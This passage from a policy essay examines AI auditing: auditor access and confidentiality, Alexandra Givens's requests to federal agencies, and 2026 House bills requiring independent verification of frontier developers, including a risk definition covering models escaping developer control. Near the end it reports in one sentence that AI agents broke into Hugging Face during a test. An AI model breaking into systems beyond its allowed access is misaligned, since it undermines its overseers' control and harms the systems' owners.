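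The strength of the confidentiality objections depends on what the audit requires. Calculating New York's ratio requires only counts of applicants and selections, and an auditor who doubts the counts can check a sample of the records on the employer's premises. The pymetrics contract protected proprietary information but left the researchers free to publish. Pensyl's concerns are stronger when an auditor needs a whole data set or the model itself, and those audits need security rules and a duty of secrecy.

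Her argument is strongest on the order of work. Internal assessment has to come first because an auditor needs records to examine. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes the same order at its member firms, where internal teams assess a model's risks and third parties may then confirm or supplement their work. But if outside audits must wait for an established auditing profession, they may be delayed for a long time, because people learn to audit by doing audits. A sensible law would begin with narrow checks that auditors can already do well, such as verifying a vendor's claimed error rates, and widen them on a fixed timetable.

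### How much of the company an auditor should see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues in the opposite direction from Pensyl. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of the leading AI developers. The paper calls for auditors to have deep access to these companies and to examine their safety and security practices as well as their models. It proposes four levels of assurance, from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

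The case is good for such companies. Someone with access only to the public chatbot cannot find out whether thieves could copy the model, whether staff ignored a worrying test result, or what the company does with models it has not released. If the company itself answered these questions, that would again be self-certification.

To audit a resume screener, an auditor needs the program, its test data and the employer's results, and perhaps interviews with the recruiters who use it. The vendor's server security matters for applicants' privacy, but reviewing it will not show why the program ranks men above women. Requiring a full company audit for every hiring tool would also burden small vendors most.

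Deep access can make an auditor better informed but also more dependent on the company. If the company grants access at its own discretion, it can refuse it the next year, which is the pressure Bak-Coleman describes. A legal right of access would weaken that pressure. There is a precedent in the Digital Services Act, under which platforms are expected to give their auditors unrestricted access to all the data the audit requires. The company would still have some influence if it chose and paid the auditor.

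Access also does not guarantee a useful finding. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this concern about the leading developers' promises to let evaluators in. An auditor could read all of HireVue's code and its engineers' messages and still not know whether the interviews pick good workers. To find out, the auditor would need records of how the people hired performed in their jobs, and those records belong to the employers.

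## Auditing standards, federal agencies and the audit bills of 2026

An auditor who has the employer's records also needs to know how to measure a fault, how large a fault is too large, and what will happen after it is reported. Vendors and employers have little reason to set strict answers to these questions, so Givens turned to government. In her March 2023 Senate testimony, she made different requests of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agencies that regulate particular sectors, and the Office of Management and Budget.

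### What Givens asked of each agency

Congress directed NIST in 2020 to write its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The framework recommends ways for an organisation to map, measure and manage an AI system's risks, and it lists qualities to check for, such as reliability, security, privacy and fairness. It sets no pass mark for fairness, so a retail chain could agree with all of it and still not know how to test a resume screener.

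Givens wanted NIST to develop the benchmarks, testbeds and standard methods of evaluating risk called for in the roadmap it had published with the framework. She also wanted "profiles" that adapt the framework to particular circumstances. These would give auditors a method, so that two auditors who ran the same standard test on the same screener should get roughly the same answer.

The roadmap asked for methods with a "socio-technical lens", which consider the people around a system as well as the software. Givens's testimony gives an example. Several states checked the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits by having software compare a selfie with a driving licence photo. California suspended 1.4 million accounts one New Year's Eve and made the holders verify themselves again. NIST's tests of face recognition algorithms can show whether an algorithm is less accurate for some groups,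 but a laboratory test on good photographs would not have predicted that the states' systems would also fail people who had older phones or did not know how to take a suitable selfie. Some of them waited weeks for a human to confirm who they were.

Besides a method, an auditor needs criteria for how bad a result has to be before it matters. Givens looked to agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the housing and education departments, which hear complaints directly and can investigate, to supply these criteria through guidance. She cited a 2022 document in which the EEOC and the Justice Department explained how disability law applies to hiring software. An auditor can turn such a document into questions, such as whether the employer offers another test to an applicant who cannot use the video interview.

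The same agencies can impose consequences. Givens said they should use their existing powers "even when faced with novel fact patterns". Suppose a vendor advertises its hiring screener as free of bias, and auditors find that it selects women at two-thirds the rate of men. Under existing law, the FTC could pursue the vendor for a deceptive claim, and the EEOC could ask the employer to justify the gap.

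A 2020 law required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to instruct federal agencies on buying and using AI, including how to assess bias. Givens asked OMB to continue that work "without delay" and to draw on the AI RMF, which would make parts of that voluntary framework binding on the agencies. An agency would then have to reject a tool that failed its audit, or stop using it.

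But OMB's instructions do not bind the states, which ran the worst systems in her testimony. Michigan ran MiDAS, and she cited court rulings against home care programmes in Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia. She asked the government to lead in funding AI as well as using it. Funding is the more promising way to influence the states, because federal money pays for much of Medicaid and Congress can attach conditions to it.

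### What the agencies did next

NTIA published its report on AI accountability in March 2024, after receiving more than 1,400 public comments, including CDT's. The report recommended that the government require independent evaluation of high-risk AI. But NTIA advises the president and has no power to impose audits, so Congress or another agency would have to act on the recommendation.

OMB acted the same month, and its memo came closest to what Givens had requested. Agencies had to identify AI that affected people's rights or safety. From December 2024 they had to stop using it unless they had assessed its impact, tested it in realistic conditions, had it independently evaluated and begun monitoring it. Senior officials could grant waivers. The independent evaluator could be another office of the same agency. That is better than leaving the job to the team that built or bought the tool, but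 a claimant wrongly accused of fraud might still doubt an agency's evaluation of its own tool.

The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025. The new version still requires testing, impact assessments and monitoring for what it calls "high-impact" AI, and agencies must still stop using a system that falls short. Assessments still have to consider civil rights, but OMB dropped the separate instruction to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. Agencies therefore have less guidance on which results should lead them to stop using a system.

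Employment guidance fared worse. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website, including the disability document that Givens had praised as an example. In April an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. The civil rights statutes did not change. Applicants can still sue, but they seldom have the evidence, and a private employer with a poor impact ratio now has less reason to expect a federal investigation.

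NIST published a generative AI profile of its framework in July 2024, but the profile covers a technology, and Givens had wanted guidance for particular sectors. NIST also housed the AI Safety Institute, which tested the most advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, work that will not produce a test for resume screeners.

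### The June draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft law that would make some outside audits compulsory. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer of such a model would have to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk if its revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by CAISI's director, to check its work every six months.

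The IVO would assess whether the developer had complied with its framework and the law, and whether the framework was good enough. The second assessment matters because a company can comply with its framework by promising one weak test and running it.

The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must do this by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

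Some smaller provisions resemble what Givens had asked of NIST. CAISI would catalogue existing methods for testing AI and assess how well they work. NIST would run a pilot to design a standard template for documenting models, adaptable to the needs of particular sectors. The listed fields include the model's name, languages and terms of service, but not error rates for different groups, which a school or employer would most want. NIST's director could add them.

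### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it is a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, changes who needs an audit, who does it and who supervises the auditor.

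| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an outside check | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Annual audit: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. Continuing assessment as well: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Who does the work | A licensed IVO | A competent third party for the annual audit, and a licensed IVO for the continuing assessment |
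| Who licenses the IVO | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

Because of the spending test, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million of AI spending over three years would need an IVO under the June draft but no outside audit under the July bill. It would still have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government of serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

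Companies in the middle tier would need the annual audit, in which a third party checks whether the company followed its own framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the audit would be as demanding as those requirements. The framework would also have to explain how the company uses a third party to assess its risks and how well its precautions work, but that assessor would not need a licence. Only the largest companies would need a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions were acceptable and report its judgement to the government.

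The bill keeps the June draft's criterion for that judgement. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring the public $40 billion in benefits but carries a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $100 billion, which makes the expected loss $1 billion. The benefits are forty times that, so the model passes, even if the developer could have halved the danger for a few million dollars. A better criterion would also take into account the cost of further safety measures, much as Givens wanted auditors of workplace tools to ask whether an alternative would work better.

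Nobody can estimate that 1% with much confidence either. Gueorguieva and colleagues at CDT observe that people agree little about which AI risks are most important and how they might arise. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate, so at least the firm selling the assessment would not have the final say on the standard.

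The bill provides for more independent audits than most of the arrangements for auditing hiring tools do. An auditor would have a legal right of access to records, systems and staff. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. Under the June draft, an IVO would have lost its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for an IVO that identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This change is sensible because the earlier rule could have discouraged IVOs from taking on the riskiest developers. However, the developer would still choose and pay the IVO, and could presumably hire a different one after a harsh report.

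After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report within 30 days of receiving it. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model, including its use inside the company, and disobeying would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The bill is weaker on dangers that are serious but not imminent. It fines companies that fail to respond to an IVO's recommendations but sets no specific fine for companies that respond by refusing them, and much would depend on the Under Secretary's regulations.

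### Whether these audits would reach hiring, housing or benefits

The audits in these bills would catch the harms Givens describes only by accident. A screener that wrongly rejected 100,000 women would cause no deaths or property damage. MiDAS did take people's money, but even with 40,000 victims, the top of Givens's range, the average loss would have had to exceed $25,000 for the total to pass $1 billion. MiDAS was also far from being a frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act requires the harm to come from a single incident.

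Most vendors of hiring or tenant-screening software would fall outside the bill, even if they built on a frontier model, because they did not train it. The IVO would question the model's developer about weapons and loss of control, and nobody would examine how the software affected the retail chain's applicants.

The report that the developer must publish with each new model would state the model's intended uses, restrictions and supported languages. This might help the vendor a little, since companies that build on other firms' models often lack such information. But the report's risk assessments would concern catastrophes, and the vendor would still have to test for bias itself.

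The FRONTIER Act therefore addresses a different problem from the one Givens described in 2023. It gives auditors of frontier developers, but not auditors of resume screeners, a right of access and somewhere to report bad results. Congress could borrow its rules on access and conflicts of interest for a law on high-risk decisions. That law would need a new criterion, because weighing a model's total benefits against its total harms would let a screener that saves employers a lot of money keep rejecting disabled applicants.

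### The dispute over state law

The bills leave out hiring and benefits, so it matters whether states could still regulate them. Both bills would leave in place New York City's audit law, which applies to employers using a tool. It is less clear whether a state could make vendors test a screener for bias before first selling it. The June draft would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models of any size. It counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer and treats testing before release as part of development, so it could well displace such a law. A state might avoid this by banning the sale of untested screeners, because the draft exempts rules about offering AI products, but the vendor would probably sue.

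The July bill poses less risk to that law because the subjects it bars states from regulating mostly concern catastrophic risk, but one clause is still troublesome. It preserves states' power to regulate the use of AI through civil rights law only if they place no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. A vendor could cite that condition to challenge a state testing rule. The better reading is that the condition limits only the exception and that the bill does not displace bias testing at all, but Congress should say so explicitly.

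Obernolte argued that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That concern is fair for frontier models, which a company trains once and sells everywhere, and fifty different incident reports would not make anyone safer. But it is a weaker reason to stop states from requiring more than the federal minimum, especially when nobody yet knows which audit methods work.

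Most of the organised opposition was to the June draft. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared a three-year loss of their power to regulate AI. The advocacy group Demand Progress, in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), announced a joint letter with unions and consumer organisations warning that the draft would in effect kill state safeguards. Ben Winters, in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"*, called the federal system the draft would create "weak and convoluted".

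The warning about state safeguards was overstated, since the draft exempted state laws on the use of AI and general laws such as those against fraud. But the critics were right that its ban on state rules covered far more than the frontier models that IVOs would check. The July bill answers much of that objection by narrowing the ban, but raises another because the ban would never expire. If the federal audits proved weak, states could not step in unless Congress changed the law.

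Civil rights groups have particular reason to care because federal agencies have retreated so far. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Leadership Conference's technology centre, includes an essay by Damon Hewitt on why state law is critical to protecting civil rights. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued its AI guidance, contributed an essay on access to jobs.

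In May 2025 the House passed a much broader restriction on the states, a provision in a budget bill that would have barred them for ten years from enforcing laws against harms caused by AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) opposed it in *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1. No statement by CDT or Givens for or against the June draft or the FRONTIER Act has been found, and opposition to a ten-year ban covering nearly all AI laws does not show what they think of a permanent but much narrower one.

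After the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats made sweeping gains, Givens said in the discussion Hendrix moderated that voters felt "deeply disempowered", distrusted both institutions and the companies, and wanted governments to take concrete action. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro saw Congress choosing between an alliance of progressives and populists who want to restrain the technology companies and a coalition of pragmatists who want faster adoption.

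The FRONTIER Act had made little visible progress by then. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing in August for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July. In the latest firm report on the House's AI bills, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) wrote on 17 September that none of the 11 bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
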